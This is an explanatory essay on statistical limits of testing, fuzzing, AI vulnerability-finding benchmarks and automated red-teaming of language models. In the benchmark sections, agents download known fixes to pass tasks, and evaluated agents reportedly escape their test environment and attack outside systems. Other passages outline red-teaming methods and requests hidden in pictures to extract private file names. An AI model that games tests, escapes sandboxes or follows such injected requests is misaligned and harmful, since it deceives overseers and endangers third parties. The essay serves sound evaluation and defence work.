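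After 10 million clean runs, the 95% bound for the viewer is 3 failures in 10 million. If people open a billion pictures, that rate would produce 300 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 300. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would require 3 billion clean runs. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 1 in 20 such tests would finish without a failure. It does not mean that this particular viewer has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below the bound.

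Other formulas give much weaker bounds from the same data. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems for regulators, uses Hoeffding's inequality and warns that this method can drastically overestimate the failure rate. For 10 million runs without a failure, Hoeffding's 95% bound is about 1 in 2,600, more than a thousand times higher than the bound from the rule of three. A developer using Hoeffding's bound could therefore fail to certify a system that is safe enough.

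Tests of language models usually involve far fewer runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all 520 could still comply with about 0.6% of such requests, or almost 6,000 in a million. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, and shows that the result depends on how failure is defined. Its strictest definition counts only harmful answers, while its broadest also counts all other non-refusals and gibberish.

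Kaur also calculates how much a test without failures should change a tester's beliefs. If a model might give harmful answers either 1% or 0.5% of the time, seeing none in 520 requests divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14, which is strong evidence for the lower one. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result divides the odds by only 1.3. A benchmark of this size can therefore provide useful evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones, even if they are catastrophic.

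The rule of three is also valid only if the test inputs resemble those the program will meet in use and the oracle catches every failure. For example, if all the test pictures have short titles, even ten million tests without a failure can't show how often the program fails on pictures with long titles.

### Fuzzing as species discovery

The rule of three uses only the number of clean runs, but a fuzzer also records which parts of the program each run reached. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares the fuzzer to an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and the path it takes through the program is its species. If almost every new input takes a path already recorded, few of the inputs the fuzzer could still generate can take a new one.

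The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next run will take a new path by dividing the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of runs. If the runs are independent, any of them could equally well have come last. The last run would have found a new path only if no other run took the same one, so the chance that it did is the fraction of runs whose path was seen once. The next run has almost the same chance of finding a new path. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

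Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, with AddressSanitizer as the oracle. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had reached 447 paths exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore 447 / 63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. At that rate, a new path should appear every 142,000 inputs, which took AFL about a minute and a half to run. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been reached exactly once. The estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million, and the expected wait for a new path had grown to 15 minutes. By the end of the week, AFL had run 973 million inputs and found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths, without a crash.

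In this scheme, an input that triggers an undiscovered crash would count as a new species, so the chance of a new crash can't exceed the chance of a new species. But the Good-Turing estimate is a weaker bound on crashes alone than the rule of three, which gives 3 / 124,800,000 for the first 24 hours, about 30 times lower. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop. At 12 hours AFL had found no crashes, but there was good reason to continue because it was still reaching new behaviour every couple of minutes.

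Böhme points out that every such claim covers only the inputs the fuzzer can generate. Google's harness for the text-conversion library never called the faulty function, so an estimate from that harness could have fallen almost to zero while the flaw remained.

The estimate can also be much too high if the tester counts blocks of code instead of whole paths, because one run can reach many new blocks. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the 100th run enters a rarely visited part of the program. The number of blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such block, which gives 3 in 100 runs, or an estimate of 0.03. In tests on eight programs, the median error of their method was one-fifth that of Good-Turing.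 A tester who waited for the Good-Turing figure to fall below a set threshold would have wasted seven times as much time as one who used their method.

### Bias from a fuzzer that learns

Shuffling the runs is legitimate only if their order doesn't matter. It does matter in coverage-guided fuzzing, because the fuzzer builds new inputs from those that worked earlier. Suppose a mutation doubles the seed picture's 20-character title in 1 of every 10,000 copies. Overrunning the 50-character space takes two doublings. If both have to happen in the same copy, the chance is 1 in 100 million. But once the fuzzer has kept a picture with a 40-character title, each copy of it needs only one more doubling, and the chance is 1 in 10,000. Millions of clean runs before the fuzzer kept that picture are therefore poor evidence about the runs that follow.

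Statisticians call this adaptive bias. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) warn that an engineer who stops when the usual estimate reaches an acceptable level is "vastly misled" and may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer. This is a harsher verdict than Böhme's in 2018, when he tested the estimators over 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs and found reasonably low bias. But even then, ten minutes into one campaign, he forecast that AFL would cover 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, and it covered 83.3%.

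Learning makes the estimate too low and counting linked blocks separately makes it too high, but a tester can't assume the two errors cancel. Lee and Böhme also tried their method on coverage-guided fuzzing, where it reduced the error by up to a factor of ten. Even so, the result is better suited to deciding when to stop a campaign than to promising users a failure rate.

### The rising cost of new flaws

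A tester who wants to lower the residual risk can buy more machines. Suppose a fuzzer triggers the viewer's easiest flaw once in a million runs, the next once in 2 million, the next once in 4 million, and so on. Doubling the number of machines would halve the time needed to find any given flaw, but would add only about one flaw to those found in a fixed time. Finding ten more flaws in that time would take 2^10 = 1,024 times as many machines.

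In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found this pattern in more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs. Doubling the number of machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines. They simulated the extra machines by rescaling time, counting what one machine found in 80 minutes as what two would find in 40. This ignores the overhead of coordinating real machines, so finding new bugs would take even more resources in practice.

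They illustrate the consequence with an imaginary contest. Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so it uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find up to five more in a month. They also estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, would have about a 15% chance or less of finding one new bug. That looks too low, since five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling. The example also extrapolates far beyond their tests on programs with known vulnerabilities, where the simulations went no higher than 256 machines.

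The result favours a defender who searches first and fixes everything they find, because the attacker is then left with the flaws that are harder to find. It is much less reassuring if the fixes are late, since an attacker with the same tool can find the same bugs with little effort. The result describes how much effort it takes to find the next flaw, but not whether the flaws ever run out.

### Whether a different searcher escapes

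Böhme and Falk state their law for "the same non-deterministic fuzzer". An AI agent that reads the code has different chances of finding each flaw. Suppose a flaw shows up in 1 of every 10 billion fuzzer runs. At 1,000 runs a second, the fuzzer needs 116 days on average to find it. An agent that takes an hour per attempt and succeeds once in 20 tries needs 20 hours on average. The leap-second flaw, which an agent reached by trying historical dates, was probably also easier for an agent to find than for a fuzzer. A program in which fuzzers have found nothing for years may therefore still contain flaws that an agent can find easily.

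The agent avoids the fuzzer's curve, but the effort it needs to find each new flaw may also rise, because it too finds the flaws that are easiest for it first and tends to find the same ones when run again on the same code. Böhme and Falk didn't test agents, so their data don't show how steeply that effort rises.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison between two language models that wrote requests intended to draw dangerous information from a target model. In one example, the more expensive writer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote more effective requests, and its best request improved faster as it wrote more. But Claude 3.5 Haiku could write ten times as many for the same money, and its best request was more effective than Sonnet's. This is evidence that two searchers can improve at different rates as they make more attempts, and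 that the more capable one isn't always better value. The experiment used requests to a language model, so it is only an analogy for finding flaws in code.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random runs are a slow way to study a system that rarely fails. Adaptive stress testing instead searches a simulator for the most likely path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots when aircraft come too close. The search looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

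The simulator models the sensors, aircraft and pilots, and random numbers decide the details of each encounter. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves its choices by trial and reward, picks the seeds that produce those numbers. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines the reward as the logarithm of each step's probability, with an infinite penalty if the encounter ends without a near collision. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the highest total is the most likely one that ends in a near collision. For example, a near collision caused by three late pilot responses, each with probability 0.1, has a probability of 1 in 1,000. It would score higher than one caused by a sensor error with a probability of 1 in a million.

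The ACAS X team tested encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also compared the prototypes with TCAS, the older system, by searching for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. This form of differential testing is useful when replacing a system that has performed well, because the search can directly target cases in which the new system is worse.

The most likely path gives engineers a concrete failure to fix first, but it doesn't measure the total risk. If 10,000 other paths each have a probability of 1 in 10 million, together they are as dangerous as the three late responses. The ranking also depends on how well the simulator represents real pilots and sensors. The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that stress tests may not cover every scenario and so give no guarantee. Engineers have also extended the method to flight management,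 self-driving cars and language models.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A language model can refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the forbidden behaviour. Two requests that the model refused in a test may have elicitation probabilities as different as 1 in 50 and 1 in 10 million. The difference helps predict what will happen after release, when people send far more requests.

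They forecast the highest probability among those later requests with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the test, fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the number of requests, and extend the line to get the forecast. A straight line means that ln p shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

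Suppose the most effective request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the most effective in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the most effective request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 1 in 460, and the most effective in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could forecast this from 1,000 requests even if the model had refused every one.

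To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

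Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate but leaves out every other wording. In a smaller trial, the researchers sampled whole answers, checked them for a keyword, and correctly predicted three times out of four whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces with importance sampling. The tester steers a model towards harmful answers so that they become common, then gives each answer less weight the more the steering raised its probability.

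Jones and colleagues forecast to at most 1,000 times the number of requests in the test, whereas a popular model may receive billions. They also assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. They acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model's answers, a case they did not study.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

A bound on the failure rate derived from random inputs does not apply to an attacker, because he can choose his input. The flaw behind the viewer's check for a 4-byte constant is triggered by about one random file in 4.3 billion, so 10 million random runs have only a 0.2% chance of triggering it. After seeing no failures, the tester correctly reports an upper bound of 3 in 10 million, and a billion random uses would produce only 0.23 failures on average. But an attacker can read the constant in the program, write it into a file that triggers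 the flaw every time, and send that file to a million people.

The tester's arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 3 in 10 million applies only to files drawn in the same way as the test files, and the attacker didn't choose his file that way. Running more random tests wouldn't help, because a lower failure rate for random files wouldn't make his file any less effective.

Kaur makes the same point about language models: a measured harm rate depends on the testing procedure as well as on the model. A skilled red team can therefore provide more evidence than a large benchmark. Suppose a red team would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark for a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much. But if the team would also break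 90% of acceptable models, failing to break a model is no evidence of which kind it is. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows them for a real red team. A failed attack is also evidence only about attackers with similar skill and access.

### What a proof assumes

A formal proof also covers the attacker's inputs. A verifier, a program that checks or searches for proofs, works from the viewer's code rather than from sample titles to show that no title of any length can make the viewer write past the 50th character. Dijkstra favoured this approach, arguing that a tester who treats a mechanism as a black box can never establish that it is correct. But he admitted that his proof for a two-line loop was so long that it infuriated him, and that a programmer who had to supply one for every simple loop could never finish a program of any size.

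The proof holds only under its assumptions. It covers only the property that someone stated, so a proof about title lengths does not cover the width of the picture. The code the verifier examined must match the program people run, and the compiler and processor must behave as the proof assumes. Böhme describes a thief who took $31 million from users of the Ethereum blockchain in July 2017 by exploiting a flaw in the code that implemented a protocol. The protocol's design had a formal proof of cryptographic soundness, but the proof did not cover the code.

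For AI models, *Bounding the Black Box* contrasts absolute proofs of a network's properties with statistical certificates, which always leave a set chance that the true failure rate is higher than certified. A solver can prove, for example, that no small change to a few input numbers will alter a small network's output. It can't yet prove that the viewer's captions never reveal too much, because nobody has defined "too much" mathematically.

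## Controlled tests of vulnerability-finding tools

Researchers measure a tool's recall by running it on programs whose flaws they already know. If the vendor plants ten flaws in a copy of the picture viewer and a tool finds seven of them, its recall on those flaws is 70%. Nobody could calculate the tool's recall on the released viewer, even if it found seven flaws there, because the total number of flaws is unknown.

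### Planted flaws and old flaws

The people who plant the flaws choose their type, their location and how hard they are to reach. Deleting a length check takes a minute, but imitating a flaw that grew out of years of changes by people who misunderstood each other's code is much harder. A recall of 70% on planted flaws therefore applies only to flaws like them. Lbath and colleagues classify such results as benchmark evidence, separate from a tool's results on real software.

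The alternative is to restore an old version of a program that contains a flaw someone has since reported and fixed. These flaws are real, but a collection of them over-represents those that existing methods can find, because all of them have already been found. The reports and fixes are also usually public, so a language model may have been trained on them, a problem known as contamination.

With either kind of test, the program may contain flaws that the testers don't know about. If a tool reports an eleventh flaw in the viewer, someone has to work out whether it is real or a false alarm.

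### Unreliable comparisons of fuzzers

Even with suitable test programs, researchers can easily compare tools badly. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined the experiments in 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every one. They then ran extensive experiments with an existing fuzzer and showed that these problems can produce wrong or misleading conclusions.

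Chance alone can make one fuzzer look better than another. Suppose two identical fuzzers each have a 50% chance of finding each of ten planted flaws in a day. If a researcher runs each fuzzer once, one will beat the other by two or more flaws about half the time. A researcher who had invented the luckier one could easily mistake its lead for an improvement, and would discover the error only by repeating the runs.

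A later review, *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024), suggests that the field improved less than it should have. It covers 150 papers published at leading venues between 2018 and 2023. The reviewers also tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers, found several deficiencies and could not fully confirm the results. Eight papers are too few to estimate how often fuzzing research goes wrong, but they show that leading venues sometimes publish results that others cannot fully confirm.

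### DARPA's two contests

In a contest, the organisers, rather than the tool's builders, set the test. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge ran from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won DARPA's later contest, the entrants built autonomous systems that detected, exploited and patched flaws, using techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution. The contest showed that machines could do all three tasks on simplified compiled programs for an artificial computer architecture, but it did not show whether they could do so on software people use.

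The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source projects. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The fullest account is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). They had access to the competition's database, but they include organisers and members of three competing teams, one of which won.

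The organisers set 48 scored tasks in 24 projects, including the network analyser Wireshark and a Java library for PDF files. Systems had to search a whole project in 16 tasks and a recent change to a project in the other 32. The organisers wrote most of the tasks' 63 known flaws by hand, modelling them on historical flaws, so that no language model could have seen them before.

A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Systems could also earn up to 1 point for correctly judging a static analyser's warning, and up to 7 for linking findings that belonged to the same flaw. A wrong link could lose a system as many points as a correct one earned. For everything except links, a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. False submissions modestly reduced the score for a task. A system that was right half the time lost 6% of that score, and one right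 40% of the time lost 13%.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Other published percentages are lower because the organisers at first counted 70 planted flaws. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, on the website of the runner-up, Trail of Bits, still gives 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but it is the share of all 63 flaws. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they identified (43 of 54).

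These totals combine the work of seven systems. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, had 43 accepted proofs after deduplication, so its own recall was at most 68%.

In the semifinal in August 2024, the entrants found 22 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024). The rise to 86% and 68% in the final does not measure technical progress alone. The final had different tasks, and its teams had their own budgets and three unscored practice rounds. The rules for scoring patches also changed. In the semifinal, a team needed its own proof of a flaw before it could score for a patch, while in the final the organisers checked patches against the proofs of all the teams.

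### What the AI Cyber Challenge measured

To see how hard the AI contest's flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzers on them, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each harness. Over three runs, the fuzzers found more than half of the flaws (34 of 63) without AI. They found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to satisfy stricter rules. The fuzzers had an advantage over the contestants because Zhang and colleagues used only harnesses that led to a known flaw.

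The contestants' systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzers missed. Reaching some of these required input that used compressed data, text encodings or complicated file formats, which a language model can work out from the source code. This is good evidence that language models can find flaws that fuzzing misses. However, 15 of the 22 were in tasks that confined the search to a recent change. Changes with a planted flaw were 163 to 1,407 lines long, so the systems had little code to search. The evidence is therefore weaker for flaws that could be anywhere in a large project.

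Some of the planted flaws were also unlike those in real software. Five were the same mistake repeated on different lines of one function, and a few were backdoors labelled with the word "flag" that a system could fix by deleting them. The organisers made many of the flaws easy to find to test whether systems could patch them and recognise duplicates.

Reliability mattered more in this contest than any search technique. Atlantis scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits' system 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to breakdowns. Trail of Bits and Theori, which came third, both did worse after a task on Wireshark that needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed their systems. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system searched poorly. A system that ran only standard techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top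 three.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of them, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects and found that the systems had patched 12 of those flaws. These discoveries are real, but they do not affect the measured recall.

### The price of a flaw

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task and compares it with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because the $152, according to Trail of Bits' slides, is the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a set of links. The slides give total spending as $359,000, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions, right and wrong, once duplicates are removed. Most of the 2,360 were probably duplicates, especially since one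 team submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

The $359,000 works out to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found and about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched. These figures overstate what a single system would spend, because seven teams were paying to find the same flaws. Atlantis spent $103,300, including the money for its patches, and had 43 accepted proofs, or about $2,400 each. None of these figures includes the two years of work spent building the systems.

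### Reproducing a flaw that someone has described

Most current benchmarks for AI agents use old flaws in real programs. For example, an agent might receive an old version of the picture viewer and a note that the function for reading titles does not check their length. The agent still has to build a picture file that triggers the flaw, which may be difficult, but it doesn't have to search the program for the flaw. This task is called reproduction, and it resembles the work of someone who starts from a published report. In open-ended discovery, the agent receives only the code and doesn't know whether the program handles the title, the width or anything else wrongly.

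CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, tests whether an agent can reproduce known flaws that OSS-Fuzz reported. The agent receives a generated description of a flaw and has to supply an input that crashes the program before the fix but not after it. This comparison is meant to make sure that the agent triggered the right flaw. But an agent that found a second, unknown flaw in the program would fail the task, because its input would crash both versions.

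*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent less help than CyberGym does. The benchmark contains 344 known flaws, 137 in the Linux kernel and the rest in V8 and SpiderMonkey, which run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. The agent is told which source files to examine, the type of flaw and the kind of error to expect, but not the faulty line or an example input. It has 90 minutes and may not use a fuzzer. This task is closer to discovery, although knowing the type of flaw and the relevant files still spares the agent much of the search.

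OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's coding tool Codex, solved 201 of the 344 tasks (58.4%), the best result among six combinations of model and software. It solved 77.4% of the kernel tasks but only 47.6% of those on the JavaScript engine V8 and 44.2% of those on another, SpiderMonkey. A program can call the kernel's functions directly, whereas a flaw in a JavaScript engine may appear only after the engine has optimised code in a particular way. None of the three open-weight models solved more than 4% of the tasks. OpenAI has since used the benchmark to evaluate GPT-5.6, so 58.4% may no longer be the highest score.

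These scores depend heavily on the oracle. Lee and colleagues run each input on three versions of the program: the faulty one, the one with the fix and the latest one. A language model then compares the results and decides whether the input triggered the intended flaw. They checked its decisions by hand and compared it with two simpler rules. For GPT-5.5 on the kernel, the results were:

| Oracle | Tasks credited | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
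|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash of the faulty version | 116 | 10 | 0 |
| A crash before the fix and a clean run after it | 52 | 2 | 56 |
| A language model comparing three versions | 102 | 3 | 7 |
| Decision by hand | 106 | – | – |

Across all the models, the before-and-after rule rejected 204 of 464 correct solutions, often because the fixed kernel still crashed at a related flaw. Lee and colleagues say that CyberGym uses a similar rule, but they tested the rule only on their own tasks. CyberGym's scores may not be wrong by the same amount, because OSS-Fuzz programs may be less likely than a kernel to keep crashing after a fix.

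### Open-ended discovery

In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026), the agent has no set target and must produce as many different crashes as it can in 30 minutes or 100 turns. It receives the source code and a harness, but no description of the flaws. The benchmark contains 77 harnesses from 43 open-source projects, each packaged with a version of the code that has at least one confirmed flaw. Some of the flaws were found by FuzzingBrain V2, a system Sheng also helped to build.

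The oracle identifies each crash by a signature, made up of the type of fault and the names of up to three functions that were running. An input counts only if it crashes the program with the same signature three times in a row. This oracle needs no fixed version and counts flaws that nobody had reported. It cannot determine whether two signatures have the same cause, so one flaw reachable by several routes may count several times. On one task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 signatures. To limit repeat counting, each task counts for at most three signatures.

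Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the three models tested, all from Anthropic, crashing 60 of the 77 programs at a cost of $193 for the whole benchmark. Any crash counted, and the model may have missed the confirmed flaw in some of the programs it crashed, so this is not a recall of 78%. No one checked whether an attacker could exploit the new crashes. Of the 77 confirmed flaws, 32 were faults other than memory errors, such as excessive memory use or an unhandled error.

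The official score is lower, at 196 points out of 579. Sheng and colleagues weight each task by its difficulty, which they measured by how the same three models performed. The 13 tasks that no model solved therefore carry the highest weight, and they account for 195 points that none of the models could have earned. Claude Opus 4.8 earned about half of the remaining 384. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that this scale is circular and plan to replace it. Until then, the count of programs crashed is the more useful result.

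Another test, on web applications, gave much lower figures. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) built five applications with 118 known flaws and asked general-purpose models to find them without access to the source code. The models found 4 to 8% of the flaws on their own and 10 to 19% with a browser and professional testing tools. The researchers were also testing their own specialised models, so they had an interest in poor results for the general ones. The large gap from the other benchmarks is still plausible, because the models could not read the code and because some web flaws, such as showing one customer another's data, do not cause a crash that would help reveal them.

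### Answers that leak

If a test uses an old flaw, an agent with internet access can find the answer in seconds. In early runs of SEC-bench Pro, agents could go online, and GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 kernel tasks. Records of these runs show that agents opened or downloaded the exact fix, or downloaded the original input that triggered the flaw. When Lee and colleagues repeated the kernel tests offline, GPT-5.5 solved 106.

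The difference of 16 tasks cannot be attributed to internet access alone, because the rules also changed. In the early runs, agents were allowed to use full administrator rights to demonstrate every flaw. The researchers later took 73 of GPT-5.5's successes on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to trigger and replayed them without those rights, and 49 failed. In the new runs, the agents adapted their attempts to the stricter rule.

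An agent working offline can't look up a fix, but it may still reproduce one from its training data. Newly planted flaws, as in the AI Cyber Challenge, are the surest protection against this, though they are less realistic. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues' later experiments used a language model whose training data ended in October 2024, before the challenge's final tasks existed. Benchmarks of old flaws can also add recent reports as projects publish them, which SEC-bench Pro's largely automatic construction makes possible, but the next model developers train may have those reports in its training data.

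### Time, money and permission

A score also depends on the time limit. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31% of SEC-bench Pro's tasks, but it ran out of time on 208 of the 344. Of the kernel tasks that it finished within 90 minutes, it solved 91%, compared with 83% for GPT-5.5. The tasks it finished were probably the easier ones, so it might not have beaten GPT-5.5 with more time. Still, the 31% reflects speed as well as skill, and an attacker may be willing to wait longer than 90 minutes.

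More spending did not guarantee a better result. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $71.58 per solved task, compared with $19.23 for GPT-5.5. In FuzzingBrain-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped on its own after a median of 51 out of 100 turns, despite instructions to search as thoroughly as possible. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually continued to the limit and did slightly better on the easier tasks.

Some models fail because their developers have restricted them. Lee and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 because safeguards blocked newer Claude models from such work on the service the team used. Dahiya and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security tests in two or three runs out of five. A benchmark that counts refusals as failures may considerably understate what someone with authorised access, or a way round the safeguards, could get from the same model.

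### False reports that cost nothing

Most of these benchmarks reward correct answers without penalizing wrong ones. SEC-bench Pro, for example, counts a task as solved if any submitted input works. On V8, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted 927 candidate inputs and solved 23 tasks, while GPT-5.5 submitted 100 and solved 49. The lack of a penalty matters little for inputs that fail to crash the program, because a machine can discard them, but it matters more for reports that a person has to read.

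Dahiya and colleagues tested models by showing each one 150 functions, about half of them vulnerable, and asking whether each function was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 92% of the vulnerable functions but also 43% of the harmless ones, so about 70% of its alarms were correct. That share would be much lower in real code, where vulnerable functions are far rarer. If 1 in 100 were vulnerable, a search of 10,000 functions would produce about 92 correct alarms and about 4,300 false ones, so only 2% would be correct. An agent that tests each suspected vulnerability would discard many of the false alarms, but the example shows that a tool can score well on a balanced benchmark and still be unusable in practice.

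The AI Cyber Challenge penalized errors, which affected the ranking. Theori's system earned more points than Trail of Bits' before the penalty, but only 32% of its patches were correct, and it fell to third place. Fuzzing Brain, in fourth place, had only 23% of its patches accepted. The team lost only 8% to the penalty, but a maintainer who received three wrong patches for every right one would probably stop reading them.

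Automatic checks can also miss wrong patches, so a benchmark that relies on them alone can overcount successes. Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's flaws to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and to a simpler agent, together with inputs that triggered them. Human reviewers examined the patches that passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the simpler agent. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without removing its cause, and others silently changed what the program did.

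### Harm done by testing

Testing these tools on real software can produce what an attacker needs. The AI Cyber Challenge produced working proofs of flaws that no maintainer had known about, and its organisers have been reporting them to the maintainers through coordinated disclosure. Runs of SEC-bench Pro also found two unknown flaws in V8, including one that let the researchers take control of the program. Google fixed that flaw and paid them $20,000. DARPA required the AI Cyber Challenge finalists to publish their systems, which both defenders and attackers can use.

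Tests can also harm outsiders directly. Lbath and colleagues write that in July 2026, agents being evaluated at OpenAI left their test environment and attacked several systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Several test designers already isolate their agents, mainly to prevent cheating. During its rounds, the AI Cyber Challenge allowed internet access only to approved language models and the resources needed to build the systems. FuzzingBrain-Bench runs all of the agent's commands without a network connection, and Lee and colleagues began running kernel tests offline after seeing agents download fixes. These measures also make it harder for an agent to reach other people's computers, but they protect those computers only if the agent cannot break out of its test environment.

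## Searching AI models for failures

Suppose again that an AI model writes the picture viewer's captions and must not reveal the names of the user's other files. A tester can search for pictures that make the model reveal one, much as a fuzzer searches for crashes. She writes requests into several pictures, runs the model on them and judges whether each caption gives away a name. Then she varies the pictures that came closest to succeeding and tries again.

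A fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code. This is nearly useless for testing a language model, because almost every picture runs the same code with different numbers. The tester needs a score instead, such as a judge's 0-to-10 rating of how much the caption reveals, or the probability that the model assigns to a forbidden caption. With the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues used for their forecasts, she can rank pictures even when none has worked so far.

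### Choosing the next input

A fixed test set leaves out the last step of the loop. Testers send every model the same requests and count the failures, which makes models easy to compare and shows whether a new version has brought back an old failure. But models may have been trained on public test sets, and the requests go out of date. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticize existing security benchmarks for still including attacks written for old generations of models.

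Mazeika and colleagues built *HarmBench* (2024) because researchers were evaluating automated red-teaming methods in ways that nobody could compare. They used the same list of forbidden behaviours for every method but let each method generate its own requests. Their first round covered 18 methods and 33 language models. They also trained a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, to judge the answers. Without a common judge, a method can look stronger because its inventors count more answers as harmful. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that the classifier agrees with human judges about as well as GPT-4 does.

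Writing test questions by hand is slow. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions for another and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. A model can write far more questions than a team of people, but if it is not given the replies, it can't build on questions that almost produced a failure.

Dziemian and colleagues list several classes of score-guided methods. Gradient-based methods use the model's parameters to calculate which small changes to a request would make the forbidden answer more probable, so the tester must be able to read those parameters. Genetic algorithms mutate and splice the best requests found so far, as AFL does with files. In iterative refinement, a second language model reads the refusal and rewrites the request. Sampling methods rely on producing a great many variations.

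Engineers can also train a language model as a tester, adjusting its parameters so that the requests it writes cause failures more often. The tester then applies what it learned to each new target. Anthropic has evaluated its models with one such tester, Shade, made by the company Gray Swan AI. If the training rewards only success, the tester may learn to repeat a few tricks instead of trying others.

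Automated behavioural audits look for failures that no single request would reveal. In Petri, an open-source tool released in 2025, an auditor model invents a situation and plays the other people in it over several turns with the model being tested. A judge then grades the whole conversation. The auditor might pose as a user who needs forty picture captions within a minute, and see whether the tested model claims to have looked at pictures it never opened. Unlike a fixed test, the auditor can follow up on anything that looks suspicious.

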